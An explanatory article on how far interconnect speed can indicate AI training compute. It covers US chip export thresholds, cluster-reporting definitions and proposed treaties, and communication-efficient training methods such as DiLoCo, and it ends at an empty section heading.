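# Interconnect speed as a proxy for AI training compute under communication-efficient training

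## What interconnect speed is and why it was taken as a sign of large-scale training

Interconnect speed is the rate at which data can pass between the chips that train or run an AI model. A large model needs far more computing than one chip can supply, so developers spread the work over thousands of chips, which exchange intermediate results over links called the interconnect. Training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations that go into training a model, is hard to observe. Link speed is easy to observe, and the largest training runs have depended on very fast links, so regulators and treaty designers have used link speed as a proxy for training compute. Newer training methods send far less data between chips, which raises the question of how much an observer can still infer about training compute from link speed.

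### Training compute and gradients

A language model is a very large set of adjustable numbers called parameters. During training, a program feeds the model a batch of text cut into tokens (words or pieces of words) and measures how badly the model predicted each next token. For each parameter, it then calculates which direction of change would reduce the error, and how strongly a small change would do so. The resulting list of numbers is called the gradient. The program uses it to adjust the parameters, then moves on to the next batch. Each round is called a step, or update, and a large run takes hundreds of thousands of them.

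Engineers measure training compute in floating-point operations (FLOP), each a single addition or multiplication. For a "dense" model, in which every parameter helps process every token, training compute is roughly 6 × parameters × training tokens. The factor of six is the sum of about two operations per parameter per token to make a prediction and about four to compute the gradient. In an example from the European Commission's 2025 guidelines, reported in PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines*, training a model with 3.8 billion parameters on 3.3 trillion tokens takes about 7.5 × 10²² FLOP. Some newer models, called mixture-of-experts models, use only a fraction of their parameters for each token, so only those active parameters are used in the formula.

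Training compute is measured in FLOP, the total number of operations performed during training. Link speed is the rate at which a piece of equipment can move data, whether or not anyone is using it. Much of the difficulty with using link speed as a proxy for training compute comes from this mismatch.

### How many chips share one training run

The simplest way to use many chips for one training run is data parallelism. Each worker (one chip, or a group of chips large enough to hold the model) keeps a full copy of the parameters and processes its own share of the batch. Because the shares contain different text, the workers compute different gradients, which they must combine before the next step to keep their copies identical. They do this with an all-reduce, an operation that averages the gradients from all workers and gives each worker the result.

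Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, use the simplest arrangement as their baseline. A central machine collects the workers' gradients, averages them and sends back the result, so each worker sends and receives one full gradient per step. Practical systems often use a ring instead. The workers pass pieces of the gradient around a circle, each adding its own contribution, and then pass the finished sums around the circle. A ring moves more data per worker but avoids congestion at the central machine.

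In either case the volume depends on the number of parameters, because the gradient has one entry per parameter. For Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, a dense model with 405 billion parameters, the gradient at 16 bits per entry is about 810 GB, and Scher and Thiergart estimate that a step took 6.2 seconds. Each worker, a group of 128 chips, would have had to send about 131 GB/s (some 1,050 Gbit/s) and receive as much. That total is far beyond an ordinary internet connection, but it averages only about 1 GB/s per chip, which is well within the capacity of a modern network card.

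Developers also split the model across chips. In tensor parallelism, several chips share one matrix multiplication. In expert parallelism, each chip holds some of the "experts" of a mixture-of-experts model, and tokens go to the chips that hold their assigned experts. Both methods require chips to exchange data many times within a training step. *Training Foundation Models on a Full-Stack AMD Platform* (Anthony, Tokpanov et al., 2025) describes the usual arrangement, in which tensor and expert parallelism stay on the fast links inside a server, and data parallelism, which needs less bandwidth, uses the links between servers.

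### The three levels of link

Quoted link speeds can differ in both their units and what they count. Chip makers tend to use gigabytes per second (GB/s) and network engineers gigabits per second (Gbit/s), and one GB/s is eight Gbit/s. Chip makers also tend to add the two directions of a link together, which doubles the figure.

Chips inside a server exchange data over short dedicated links. NVIDIA, the largest maker of AI chips, calls its version NVLink and lists speeds per chip of 900 GB/s for its Hopper generation, 1,800 GB/s for Blackwell and 3,600 GB/s for Rubin. These figures count both directions, so Blackwell's is 900 GB/s each way. The links once joined eight chips and now join up to 72 in a single rack, so "inside a server" has become a loose description.

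Each chip usually has its own network card for communication between servers or racks. In the AMD cluster that Anthony and colleagues measured, each chip has a 400 Gbit/s (50 GB/s) card, compared with about 450 GB/s inside the server. Microsoft's *Infinite scale* (2025) reports 800 Gbit/s (100 GB/s) between Blackwell chips in different racks of its Fairwater data centres. In both systems, the connection outside the server or rack is one ninth as fast as the connection inside it. NVIDIA has announced network cards that provide 1.6 Tbit/s (200 GB/s) per chip for its Rubin systems.

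Data travel between sites over optical fibre. The Korean operator KT sells dedicated lines of 800 Gbit/s between AI data centres, according to the IEEE ComSoc Technology Blog's *KT’s 800 Gbps “AI-Dedicated Lines” for AI Data-Center Interconnects*. Companies that lay their own fibre can reach much higher speeds. In *Could decentralized training solve AI’s power problem?*, the research institute Epoch AI assumes 64 channels of 800 Gbit/s on each pair of fibres, or 51 Tbit/s per pair, and a cable holds many pairs.

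| Link | Example | GB/s, each way | Gbit/s, each way | Who shares it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chip to chip, inside a server or rack | NVLink, Blackwell generation | 900 | 7,200 | one chip |
| Server to server | Microsoft Fairwater | 100 | 800 | one chip |
| Site to site | KT dedicated line | 100 | 800 | the whole site |
| Home internet, for comparison | typical upload | 0.0075 | 0.06 | one household |

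The last column matters as much as the speeds, because a site-to-site line can have the same nominal speed as a network card, but every chip at the site has to share it. If 100,000 chips shared a full fibre pair at 51 Tbit/s, each would have about half a gigabit per second, less than a thousandth of its bandwidth to neighbouring chips in the same building.

### Why ordinary training needs fast links

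A deliberately extreme case shows most clearly what happens when a link is too slow. In *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025), Epoch AI asks how long it would take to train a model like DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese mixture-of-experts model with 671 billion parameters, using plain data parallelism over home connections with 60 Mbit/s of upload speed.

DeepSeek trained the model on 14.8 trillion tokens. With 63 million tokens in each batch, that makes about 235,000 updates. At every update a worker has to send and receive a number for each parameter, and at 32 bits per number the volume is

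2 × 671 billion × 32 bits ≈ 43 trillion bits.

At 60 million bits per second, each exchange takes a little over 8 days, so 235,000 updates would take about 5,000 years. Recruiting more volunteers would not help, because every worker has to wait for the exchange to finish.

*Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (Zhao, Deng and colleagues, 2025) reports a step time of about 20 seconds for the real run, on 2,048 chips with a 400 Gbit/s network card each. At that pace, 235,000 steps take 54 days. To transfer Epoch AI's 43 trillion bits within one 20-second step, a worker would need about 2,100 Gbit/s (270 GB/s). One DeepSeek server, with eight cards, has 3,200 Gbit/s. The hardware that AI companies buy is therefore fast enough, while a household connection is about 35,000 times too slow.

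Epoch AI offers this crude calculation as a point of contrast. It ignores that no home computer could hold a model of this size, and it assumes the most wasteful way of sharing updates. Communication-efficient methods reduce all three of its inputs: how often the workers synchronise, how many numbers they send and how many bits each number takes. But for conventional training, the conclusion holds by a wide margin. Epoch AI finds that even if each synchronisation could take ten minutes, 60 Mbit/s would limit the workers to a model of about 600 million parameters, a thousandth the size of DeepSeek-V3.

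### Why governments wanted a proxy

Governments care about training compute because it gives an early indication of what a model may be able to do. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, gives several reasons for using it. More compute has been associated with more capable models. Developers can estimate how much they will use before training starts, and outsiders can in principle check the amount without seeing the model. Compute also tracks cost, so a rule based on it applies to the developers with the most resources. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) adds that large-scale training takes thousands of specialised chips in a building that uses a lot of power, and that only a few firms control key steps in making those chips.

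Compute is only loosely related to capability, and Erben and colleagues think the relation is getting looser as developers find more efficient methods and use more of their compute in the stages after the main training run. Link speed is a proxy for training compute, which is itself a proxy for capability. This weakens any argument that fast links indicate dangerous models, but it doesn't settle whether they indicate large training runs.

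Compute also has a practical drawback, because nobody outside the company can watch the operations as they happen. A regulator can ask for the total, but then has to verify the answer and find developers who never reported a run. Erben and colleagues suggest ways to find these developers, including a register of large computing clusters. The regulator would then need a way to decide which clusters belong on the register. Counting chips is not quite enough, because until recently ten thousand chips could not train one large model together unless they could exchange data quickly.

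Link speed looked like a good way to fill the gap. Manufacturers print it on the data sheet, so export officials don't have to test for it. Scher and Thiergart stress that inspectors can look at cables, switches and network cards without access to anyone's code. Long-distance links are even harder to hide because laying huge amounts of fibre between data centres requires large construction projects, as Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet* points out. But Scher and Thiergart concede that an operator who can easily change the networking equipment can also easily break an agreement.

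Interconnect speed was taken as a sign of large-scale training because large training runs needed fast links. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (Kryś, Sharma and Egan, 2025) describes the traditional arrangement as a single large data centre full of tightly connected chips, with specialised equipment providing the very high bandwidth needed for synchronisation. Epoch AI observes that many proposals for monitoring AI still depend on training over the open internet staying far behind the frontier.

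### Three uses of the metric, and how to judge them

Rules and proposals have used link speed in three ways. A chip-level threshold covers a chip if its data-transfer rate exceeds a stated figure. A cluster definition treats machines as one cluster if, among other conditions, the links between them run faster than a stated speed. A traffic cap limits the data that may pass between groups of chips, and is meant to allow inference (running a finished model to produce outputs) but prevent large-scale training.

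The traffic cap relies on chips exchanging far more data in training than they take in when serving users. Scher and Thiergart estimate that a group of 128 chips running Llama 3.1 405B for users takes in about 85 kilobytes of text per second, while the same group would exchange 131 GB/s in training, about 1.5 million times as much. A chip-level threshold can't use this difference, because it applies before anyone knows what the buyer will do with the chip. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) discusses a hybrid, in which firmware or dedicated circuits on the chip would limit how fast it can communicate or how many other chips it can connect to.

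A false negative here is a large training run that a rule misses because its chips fall below the threshold, the links between its machines are too slow for them to count as a cluster, or its traffic is low enough to fit under the cap. Communication-efficient training makes false negatives the pressing concern. Kryś and colleagues note that two start-ups, Prime Intellect and Nous Research, have trained models of around 10 billion parameters over ordinary internet connections between continents. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute (2026)* cites a warning by Ramiah and colleagues that restrictions on networking are of "increasingly questionable" use. According to Epoch AI, the start-ups' runs used about a thousandth of the compute of the largest models of 2025, so how serious it is to miss them depends on how much compute a rule counts as "large".

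The rule also produces false positives, catching hardware or traffic unrelated to large-scale training. Inference is the main source. NVIDIA markets NVLink for both training and inference, and fast links can make inference much faster. When DeepSeek-V3's experts are spread over many chips to serve users, the links limit the speed. Zhao and colleagues give a theoretical maximum of about 67 tokens per second for each user at 50 GB/s, and about 1,200 at 900 GB/s. A chip with fast links may therefore never be used for training.

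The metric must also rise and fall with compute, and one that separates today's large runs from today's small ones could still fail this part of the test. One rack of 72 Blackwell chips and a campus with a thousand such racks have the same NVLink speed per chip, although the campus can do a thousand times as much training in the same period. The speed also doubled from Hopper to Blackwell and doubles again with Rubin, regardless of how the chips are used, so a fixed threshold covers more ordinary hardware with each generation. Traffic is closer to the activity that regulators care about, but it does not follow compute reliably either. Zhao and colleagues put DeepSeek-V3 at about 250 billion operations per training token, and a dense model of 405 billion parameters at 2,448 billion. DeepSeek-V3 has more parameters in total, so its gradient is larger in plain data parallelism. At equal batch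 size and numerical precision, it would send about sixteen times as much gradient data per operation, even before any technique to reduce communication is applied.

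## Rules that have used interconnect speed, and how they fared

The chip-level threshold has the fullest record of the three uses. The United States added one to its export controls in October 2022, NVIDIA designed products to stay below it, and the government removed it a year later. Of the two American cluster definitions that set a link speed, one lasted fifteen months and the other never took effect.

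### The October 2022 threshold

The US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs export controls, published the chip threshold in *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022). It wanted to keep advanced chips, and the large computers built from them, out of China's weapons and surveillance programmes.

The rule covered a chip only if it met two conditions (Patel, Xie and colleagues, 2023, *Wafer Wars*). One was a performance score of at least 4,800, calculated by multiplying the trillions of operations the chip can do per second by the number of bits in each number it works on. A chip that does 300 trillion 16-bit operations per second scores 300 × 16 = 4,800, as does one that does 600 trillion 8-bit operations per second.

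The other condition was link speed. According to the law firm ArentFox Schiff's *Summary of ECCN Changes* (2022), the rule covered chips that had, or could be programmed to have, a total transfer rate of 600 GB/s or more over all their inputs and outputs. The total included both directions, so 600 GB/s meant 300 GB/s (2,400 Gbit/s) each way. The total excluded traffic between the chip and its volatile memory, which holds the model while the chip runs it.

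BIS targeted link speed because buyers can combine chips with fast links to each other into data centres and supercomputers, according to Fortune (2023). The condition also kept the rule from covering graphics cards for games, which may do a great deal of arithmetic but have few fast connections to other cards. BIS did not want to stop people in China from buying those. But because the rule covered only chips that met both conditions, a manufacturer could escape it by failing either one.

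### The A800 and the H800

NVIDIA kept a new chip, the A800, outside the rule by reducing its link speed. A Chinese distributor was advertising the chip by early November 2022, a month after the rule came out. Its transfer rate was 400 GB/s, compared with 600 GB/s for the similar A100, according to a Reuters report carried by Euronews (2022). NVIDIA told Reuters that the A800 met the government's "clear test" and that nobody could program it to go faster. The rule also covered chips that a buyer could speed up later, so NVIDIA needed the A800's limit to be permanent.

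NVIDIA followed with the H800, a version of the newer H100. Zhao and colleagues put its NVLink speed at 400 GB/s, down from the H100's 900. The rule counted all of a chip's connections, not only NVLink, which may be why NVIDIA stayed so far below the 600 GB/s threshold. The H800 was also slower at 64-bit arithmetic, which matters for scientific simulation but very little for training language models.

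NVIDIA's A800 and H800 sales to China were legal and large. Fortune reports that in August 2022 NVIDIA estimated that the first restrictions put $400 million of quarterly sales at risk. Patel and colleagues write that NVIDIA shipped hundreds of thousands of A800s and H800s to China, and that they performed almost identically in real AI work to the chips they replaced.

The H800 lost more than half of the H100's link speed but little of its usefulness, because NVIDIA slowed only the links between chips in the same server. An H100 can send 450 GB/s over those links, and an H800 200 GB/s. To reach a chip in another server, both usually send data through a network card that carries 50 GB/s, so the card was the bottleneck both before and after the cut. A run on thousands of chips depends heavily on traffic between servers, which the export rule did not restrict. The cut mainly hurt tensor parallelism,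 which relies on the links inside a server.

### Why BIS dropped the parameter

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) replaced the rule on 17 October 2023. Its press release, *Commerce Strengthens Restrictions on Advanced Computing Semiconductors*, states that the new version no longer uses "interconnect bandwidth" to identify restricted chips. It cites public comments, recent technology and an analysis of how the first rule had worked. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, points out that NVIDIA had designed its chips for China around this parameter.

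In the full rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security (2023) reports that it had spent the year studying how well the controls worked, and had learned that certain chips outside the controls could train AI models nearly as well as the chips they covered. It wanted to control chips that fell below the 2022 parameters but were still useful for training advanced AI with military applications. It also wanted to prevent "technical workarounds", and its main example was a buyer who gets around a limit on powerful chips by ordering a larger number of small ones.

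The document is inconsistent about the parameter itself. One company had asked BIS to define "aggregate bidirectional transfer rate" and explain how to calculate it, which suggests that the figure was harder to read off a data sheet than its supporters assumed. BIS replied that it was keeping the parameter and had clarified the technical notes. But the new control criteria later in the same document contain no transfer rate, and both the press release and CSET's analysis confirm that BIS removed it. The reply looks like a leftover from an earlier draft.

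BIS replaced link speed with performance density, which is the performance score (now called total processing performance) divided by the area of the chip's logic circuits in square millimetres. The two measures work together as follows for chips made for data centres.

| Total processing performance | Performance density | Treatment of exports to China |
|---|---|---|
| 4,800 or more | any | licence, which BIS will normally refuse |
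| 1,600 or more | 5.92 or more | licence, which BIS will normally refuse |
| 2,400 to 4,800 | 1.6 to 5.92 | seller notifies BIS, which has 25 days to object |
| 1,600 or more | 3.2 to 5.92 | seller notifies BIS, which has 25 days to object |

If a manufacturer split a chip that scores 4,800 into three that score 1,600 each, all three would have fallen below the 2022 performance threshold. Under the 2023 rule, each needs a licence if its logic occupies less than about 270 square millimetres, because 1,600 / 270 is about 5.92, the rule's threshold for score per square millimetre. The manufacturer could spread the same circuits over a larger area, but the chip would then cost more to make.

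BIS had used link speed to judge whether a buyer could combine chips into something larger. With performance density, it assumed that a buyer could combine them and considered only how much modern computing power each chip offered. Density is also a proxy, which CSET describes as one for how advanced a chip is, but a manufacturer could not lower it without making the chip worse at arithmetic or more expensive.

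Removing a condition could only widen the rule. Patel and colleagues list Intel and AMD chips that came under control along with the A800 and H800. They were surprised that the rule also covered NVIDIA's L4, a processor so modest that even advocates of tough controls had not asked for its inclusion. CSET notes that the new criteria cover high-end gaming chips and weaker data-centre chips, a range well beyond the chips that frontier training needs. BIS had closed a gap but created more false positives, and it reduced their impact by treating chips more lightly if they are not designed or marketed for data centres. Link speed still plays a small part in that distinction because, according to CSET, a socket for high-bandwidth connections is one of the features that can mark a chip as a data-centre product.

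### DeepSeek-V3

DeepSeek-AI's *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report*, published at the end of 2024, is the best evidence of what the 2022 threshold had allowed. It describes how the company trained its model on 2,048 H800s. In the company's own benchmark tests, the model matched leading closed models of the time, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

DeepSeek-V3 uses 37 billion parameters for each of its 14.8 trillion training tokens, so the usual formula gives

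6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

Zhao and colleagues' figure of 250 billion operations per token gives a slightly higher total of 3.7 × 10²⁴ operations. The main training run took 2.664 million chip-hours, so each chip sustained about 340 trillion operations per second. Later stages brought the total to 2.788 million chip-hours. DeepSeek puts their cost at $5.6 million, assuming a rent of $2 per chip-hour and excluding all earlier research and test runs.

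The engineers had to work around the slower links, and both papers explain how. They avoided tensor parallelism during training because it was inefficient at the reduced NVLink speed. They used pipeline parallelism instead, in which each group of chips holds a few consecutive layers of the model and passes its results to the next group. They divided the layers into 16 stages and spread the experts within each stage over 64 chips in eight servers.

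Spreading the experts this widely creates a lot of traffic, since each token is sent to eight experts and the results are sent back. DeepSeek-AI found that this exchange took about as long as the computation, so chips doing them in turn would have been idle about half the time. It therefore used a schedule called DualPipe, in which the chips process two small batches moving through the model in opposite directions and compute on one while the other's data is in transit. According to DeepSeek-AI, this overlaps nearly all the communication with computation, but it requires each chip to hold two copies of its share of the parameters.

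DeepSeek's engineers also cut the traffic. Without a limit, a token's eight experts could sit in eight different servers, and the token would have to cross the network eight times. The engineers limited each token to experts in at most four servers. The token crosses the network once per server, and NVLink delivers it to the right chips inside. The engineers also sent tokens to the experts at 8 bits per number instead of 16, but kept the return at 16 bits to protect accuracy. This reduced the round trip from four bytes per number to three.

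DeepSeek-AI's figures indicate that the unrestricted network card limited the heaviest traffic in the run, while NVLink had capacity to spare even after NVIDIA slowed it to satisfy the export rule. The company puts the reduced NVLink's usable speed at 160 GB/s, 3.2 times the network card's 50 GB/s. In the time a token takes to reach a server over the network, NVLink can therefore pass it on to about 3.2 experts inside that server. With four servers, that allows about 13 experts per token without extra communication time, and the model uses eight.

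The slower links did have drawbacks. Zhao and colleagues call the reduced speed a challenge, and report that up to 20 of each H800's 132 processor blocks handled communication during training and were unavailable for computation. Some of that would have been necessary on an H100 too. Without a matching run on H100s, nobody can say how much time or money DeepSeek lost to the export rule, and chip-hours don't measure the engineering effort.

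Even so, the case counts heavily against the chip-level threshold. Within months, a manufacturer brought a chip under the limit without making it much less useful, and a capable team then trained a leading model on it. A chip's link speed proved to be a weak proxy for the amount of training it could support.

DeepSeek-V3 was trained on 2,048 chips in a single cluster, each with its own fast network card. The run depended on moving every token between servers, layer after layer, and the same method would fail over a slow line between two sites. The run therefore doesn't prove that large-scale training no longer needs fast links, though it is sometimes taken as proof. Whether other methods would work over a slow line is a separate question.

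### The H20 and the H200

NVIDIA got around the 2023 rule with a chip called the H20. Whereas the H800 had reduced link speed but full arithmetic performance, the H20 had the full 900 GB/s of NVLink and a performance score just under 2,400, about a seventh of the H100's. Patel and colleagues had expected the rule to end this kind of product design. They wrote that NVIDIA had "no way to really game these rules", short of going back to the technology of its V100 from 2017.

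The H20 also had faster memory than the H100. Memory bandwidth, the rate at which a chip can read from its own memory, often limits inference speed because the chip must read the model's active parameters for every token it produces. The faster memory made the H20 a good chip for serving users, even though it was a poor one for training.

In April 2025, the US government told NVIDIA that it would need a licence to sell the H20 to China. According to NVIDIA's securities filing that month, the requirement also covered any other chip that matched the H20's memory bandwidth, its interconnect bandwidth or a combination of the two. The government said it was concerned that the chips might end up in a Chinese supercomputer. Through this notice to a manufacturer, it brought interconnect speed back into export controls eighteen months after BIS had removed it.

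The 2022 threshold controlled only chips with both high performance and fast links, so a manufacturer could exempt a chip by slowing its links. Under the April 2025 notice, either fast memory or fast links could be enough to bring a chip under control. A manufacturer could no longer exempt a chip by slowing only one of them, and reducing its arithmetic performance would not help.

BIS dropped link speed from its criteria again in January 2026, when it opened a route for selling the H200, a much stronger chip, to China. Instead of presuming refusal, it agreed to consider applications case by case for chips with a total processing performance below 21,000 and a memory bandwidth below 6,500 GB/s. The H200 meets both limits, with a total processing performance of about 15,800 and a memory bandwidth of 4,800 GB/s. Its NVLink speed of 900 GB/s doesn't count toward either limit. The 2022 rule, by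 contrast, measured link speed and explicitly excluded memory traffic.

### Definitions of a cluster

A cluster definition, unlike a chip-level threshold, takes account of how many chips a buyer puts together. The chip rules of the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) contain an older cluster definition based on physical space instead of link speed. They restrict exports for use in a Chinese "supercomputer", meaning a system that can perform at least 100 petaflops in 64-bit arithmetic or 200 in 32-bit (a petaflop is 10¹⁵ operations per second) within 41,600 cubic feet, roughly a hall 17 metres square and 4 metres high. When a company asked in 2023 whether the type of interconnect mattered, BIS answered that supercomputers typically have thousands of processor cores in one place, on a fast network such as InfiniBand or Ethernet, but that this was a description and not an extra requirement.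 It added that computers connected over the internet across long distances do not qualify, so capacity at separate sites is not counted together, however closely the machines work together.

Another comment in the same document points out that, under any definition of this kind, an operator can buy a system below the limit and quietly enlarge it later, so an exporter who checks at the time of sale may learn nothing useful. BIS replied that exporters need not collect statements from every computer user in China, and that it would keep adding known supercomputer operators to its list of restricted organisations.

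Limits on cluster size may have affected DeepSeek more than limits on interconnect speed did. Zhao and colleagues write that their network design could have connected 16,384 chips, but that "policy and regulatory constraints" kept the cluster to just over two thousand. They do not name the constraints, which could have been the supercomputer rule, the supply of chips or something else.

Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed in October 2023, used link speed to define a computing cluster. It required companies to report any set of machines in a single data centre that were connected by networking of more than 100 Gbit/s and could in theory together perform 10²⁰ operations per second in AI training. The connection could be indirect, so if machine A had a fast link to B and B to C, all three belonged to the cluster.

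The capacity threshold was high. A cluster at the threshold, running at full speed, would take less than twelve days to perform 10²⁶ operations, the total at which the order also required developers to report a model. DeepSeek's cluster easily met the link-speed condition, with 400 Gbit/s per chip, but a cluster like that would have been too small to report. It sustained only about 7 × 10¹⁷ operations per second, less than a hundredth of the capacity threshold.

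The single-site condition left a more obvious gap. An H100 can perform about 10¹⁵ 16-bit operations per second, so about 100,000 of them would reach the limit of 10²⁰. A company with 60,000 at each of two sites would exceed the limit by a fifth in total, but neither site would count, even if the fastest fibre on the market connected them.

In September 2024, BIS proposed a permanent reporting rule that raised the link-speed threshold to 300 Gbit/s and dropped the requirement that the machines be in one data centre. On a plain reading, the company with two sites would have to report them as one cluster if the line between them ran faster than 300 Gbit/s, although the phrase "data center networking" might not cover long-distance lines.

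This made link speed far more important. Under the executive order, it separated clusters from unconnected machines in the same building, and hardly any serious training facility would have been too slow to count as a cluster. Under the proposal, it also decided whether two distant sites were one cluster or two, and a single speed threshold is poorly suited to that. KT's 800 Gbit/s line would join the two sites in the example, although it provides only about 13 Mbit/s for each of the 60,000 chips at one end. A 200 Gbit/s line would leave them separate. If a training method works over the faster line, it may well work over the slower one with some further compression, so the operator would have a reason to order the slower line, much as NVIDIA had a reason to reduce the A800's interconnect speed.

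The proposal never faced that test. BIS had not made it final when President Trump rescinded the executive order in January 2025.

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher et al., 2025) proposes a much stricter definition. Its draft treaty would require registration of any set of chips with more computing capacity than 16 H100s, about a six-thousandth of the American figure. Chips belong to the same set if they are in the same place, if the total bandwidth between their servers exceeds 25 Gbit/s, or if someone has networked them to work on a task together.

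| Definition | Link speed | Capacity | Does it add up separate sites? |
|---|---|---|---|
| BIS "supercomputer" | none | 100 petaflops (64-bit) or 200 (32-bit) | No |
| Executive Order 14110 | over 100 Gbit/s | 10²⁰ operations per second | No |
| BIS proposal, 2024 | over 300 Gbit/s | 10²⁰ operations per second | Probably, if the line between them is fast enough |
| Scher and colleagues, 2025 | over 25 Gbit/s in total, as one of three alternatives | 16 H100s | Yes, if a fast enough line connects them or they work together |

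Under this draft, the company with 120,000 chips would have to register no matter which line it ordered, and so would the operator of three ordinary eight-chip servers in one room. Because the 25 Gbit/s threshold is a total, a few hundred home connections at 60 Mbit/s would also reach it.

The third alternative closes the loophole for slow links, because it does not depend on speed. But an inspector can't verify it by looking at cables and switches, because it depends on what the chips are doing.

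## Theory: how much data training must send between machines

A training run can work over a slow connection only if the machines have time to send all the data they must exchange. For ordinary data parallelism, a short formula gives the connection speed they need.

### The speed that data parallelism needs

Suppose K workers combine their updates with a ring all-reduce, and each cuts its update into K pieces. Adding up the pieces takes K − 1 passes, and sending the finished sums to everyone takes another K − 1. Each pass moves one Kth of the update, so in total a worker sends

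2 × (K − 1) ÷ K × the size of the update.

With many workers this comes close to twice the size of the update, and each worker receives as much as it sends. Adding workers therefore hardly changes the speed that each one needs, which is

link speed ≈ 2 × parameters × bytes per parameter ÷ time between synchronisations.

For a model with 70 billion parameters, 2-byte gradients and a step every 10 seconds, each worker has to send 280 GB per step, which requires 28 GB/s, or 224 Gbit/s. The worker here would be an island, meaning a group of chips with fast links inside it and slow links to other groups, and the whole island would share that bandwidth.

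An island can reduce the requirement in three ways, and the savings multiply: it can take 100 steps between synchronisations, send 4-bit numbers instead of 16-bit ones, and send only a quarter of the entries.

| Method | Data sent per synchronisation | Time between synchronisations | Link speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary data parallelism | 280 GB | 10 s | 224 Gbit/s |
| With 100 local steps | 280 GB | 1,000 s | 2.24 Gbit/s |
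| Also with 4-bit values | 70 GB | 1,000 s | 0.56 Gbit/s |
| Also with a quarter of the entries | 17.5 GB | 1,000 s | 0.14 Gbit/s |

The total saving is a factor of 1,600. According to *Decentralized Training Looms*, a blog post by the start-up Pluralis Research, which develops such methods, internet bandwidth is about 100 to 1,000 times lower than bandwidth inside a data centre. In theory, the saving is therefore large enough to make up for the difference. Local steps alone bring the average traffic below 25 Gbit/s, the lowest link speed in the cluster definitions.

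The formula also shows how loosely traffic is tied to training compute. Between two synchronisations, a worker training a dense model performs about 6 × parameters × tokens operations. Dividing the data sent by this number cancels the parameters:

bytes sent per operation ≈ bytes per parameter ÷ (3 × local steps × tokens per worker per step).

If the island in the example processes 4 million tokens per step, it performs about 1.7 × 10¹⁷ operations per second, the output of about 420 H100s at 40% of their peak speed. This rate is the same in every row of the table, whether the line carries 224 Gbit/s or 0.14 Gbit/s. To calculate the compute from the traffic, an observer would need to know the number of local steps, the batch size and the format of the updates, all of which the operator chooses.

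Larger batches reduce the traffic per operation without any new method. But *Local SGD Converges Fast and Communicates Little* (Stich, 2018) points out that this has a limit, because performance tends to suffer when batches become too large.

### Local steps and DiLoCo

Stich analyses local stochastic gradient descent (local SGD), the simplest way to synchronise less often. SGD, the basic training rule, subtracts a small multiple of the gradient from the parameters at every step. In local SGD, each worker applies this rule to its own copy of the parameters for H steps, and then all workers replace their copies with the average. With H = 1, this is ordinary data parallelism.

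Douillard, Feng and colleagues (2023), in *DiLoCo*, adapted the idea to language models at Google DeepMind. Their method uses two optimisers, the rules that turn gradients into changes to the parameters. All islands start from the same parameters, θ. Each trains for H steps on its own share of the data with the inner optimiser, AdamW, which is standard for language models and adjusts the step size separately for each parameter. The k islands then hold different parameters θ₁, θ₂ and so on, and they average how far each has moved:

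Δ = average of (θ − θᵢ) over the k islands.

Douillard and colleagues call Δ the outer gradient, because the outer optimiser treats it as if it were a gradient. For this they chose Nesterov momentum, which keeps a running total, m, of past outer gradients. In its usual form, the outer update is

m ← μ × m + Δ

θ ← θ − η × (Δ + μ × m).

The number μ, between 0 and 1, sets how quickly the effect of past movements fades, and η is the outer learning rate. If the islands keep moving the same way, m grows and the shared parameters move further in that direction. With μ = 0 and η = 1, the new θ is the average of the islands' parameters. In the paper's tests, an outer optimiser without momentum performed poorly.

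The outer gradient has one entry per parameter, so each exchange is as large as in ordinary data parallelism. The entire reduction in data sent comes from making fewer exchanges, and Douillard and colleagues settled on one every 500 steps.

DiLoCo lowers the average traffic but not the peak, and the islands stop computing while they exchange data. In the example, sending 280 GB over a 2.24 Gbit/s line takes 1,000 seconds, as long as the 100 steps of computation before it, so the chips would be idle half the time. To keep them busy 95% of the time with DiLoCo alone, the operator would need a line of about 43 Gbit/s.

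### Streaming DiLoCo

*Streaming DiLoCo with overlapping communication* (Douillard, Donchev and colleagues, 2025) removed most of the waiting. The method divides the model into fragments of three layers each, and the islands synchronise one fragment at a time. With H = 100 and two fragments, the islands would exchange one at steps 100, 200 and so on, and the other at 150, 250 and so on. Each fragment still trains for 100 steps between exchanges, so the total volume stays the same, but the peak falls to the fragment's share of the model, which is an eighth for a model with 24 layers.

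The islands also keep training while the data are in transit. An island sends its outer gradient for a fragment and applies the combined result a few steps later. By then its own copy has moved on, so it mixes the two:

new fragment = α × own copy + (1 − α) × synchronised copy.

The island would ignore the others if α were 1, and would discard the steps it took while waiting if α were 0. Douillard and colleagues advise overlapping by at most five steps, because longer overlaps save little extra time.

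This limit makes the fragments essential. If the model in the example has 80 layers, it divides into 27 fragments, and the islands exchange one about every 37 seconds, or just under four steps. Each fragment can use the line until the next is due, so the line runs continuously at the 0.56 Gbit/s in the table. If the islands overlapped communication and computation without dividing the model, they would have to send all 70 GB within five steps, which would require a line of about 11 Gbit/s.

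*Factored Gossip DiLoCo* (2026) found that overlap alone can also make training unstable. With a five-step overlap on an undivided model of 1.5 billion parameters, training diverged (the error grew instead of shrinking) after about 900 steps with one group of settings and about 500 with another. The paper concludes that dividing the model also keeps training stable. The tests used a reimplementation because the original code was not public, but its details were checked with the original developers.

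Douillard and colleagues built a simulator to estimate the link speeds such a system would need. For chips to spend 95% of their time computing, ordinary data parallelism needed links of 100, 200 and 300 Gbit/s for models of 1, 10 and 100 billion parameters. The full streaming method, with 4-bit updates, needed between 1 and 5 Gbit/s for all three. This requirement stays roughly flat as models grow because a larger model takes longer to compute each step, which leaves more time for the exchange. The simulator covers only the link between sites and ignores delays on the links inside each site.

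### Making each update smaller

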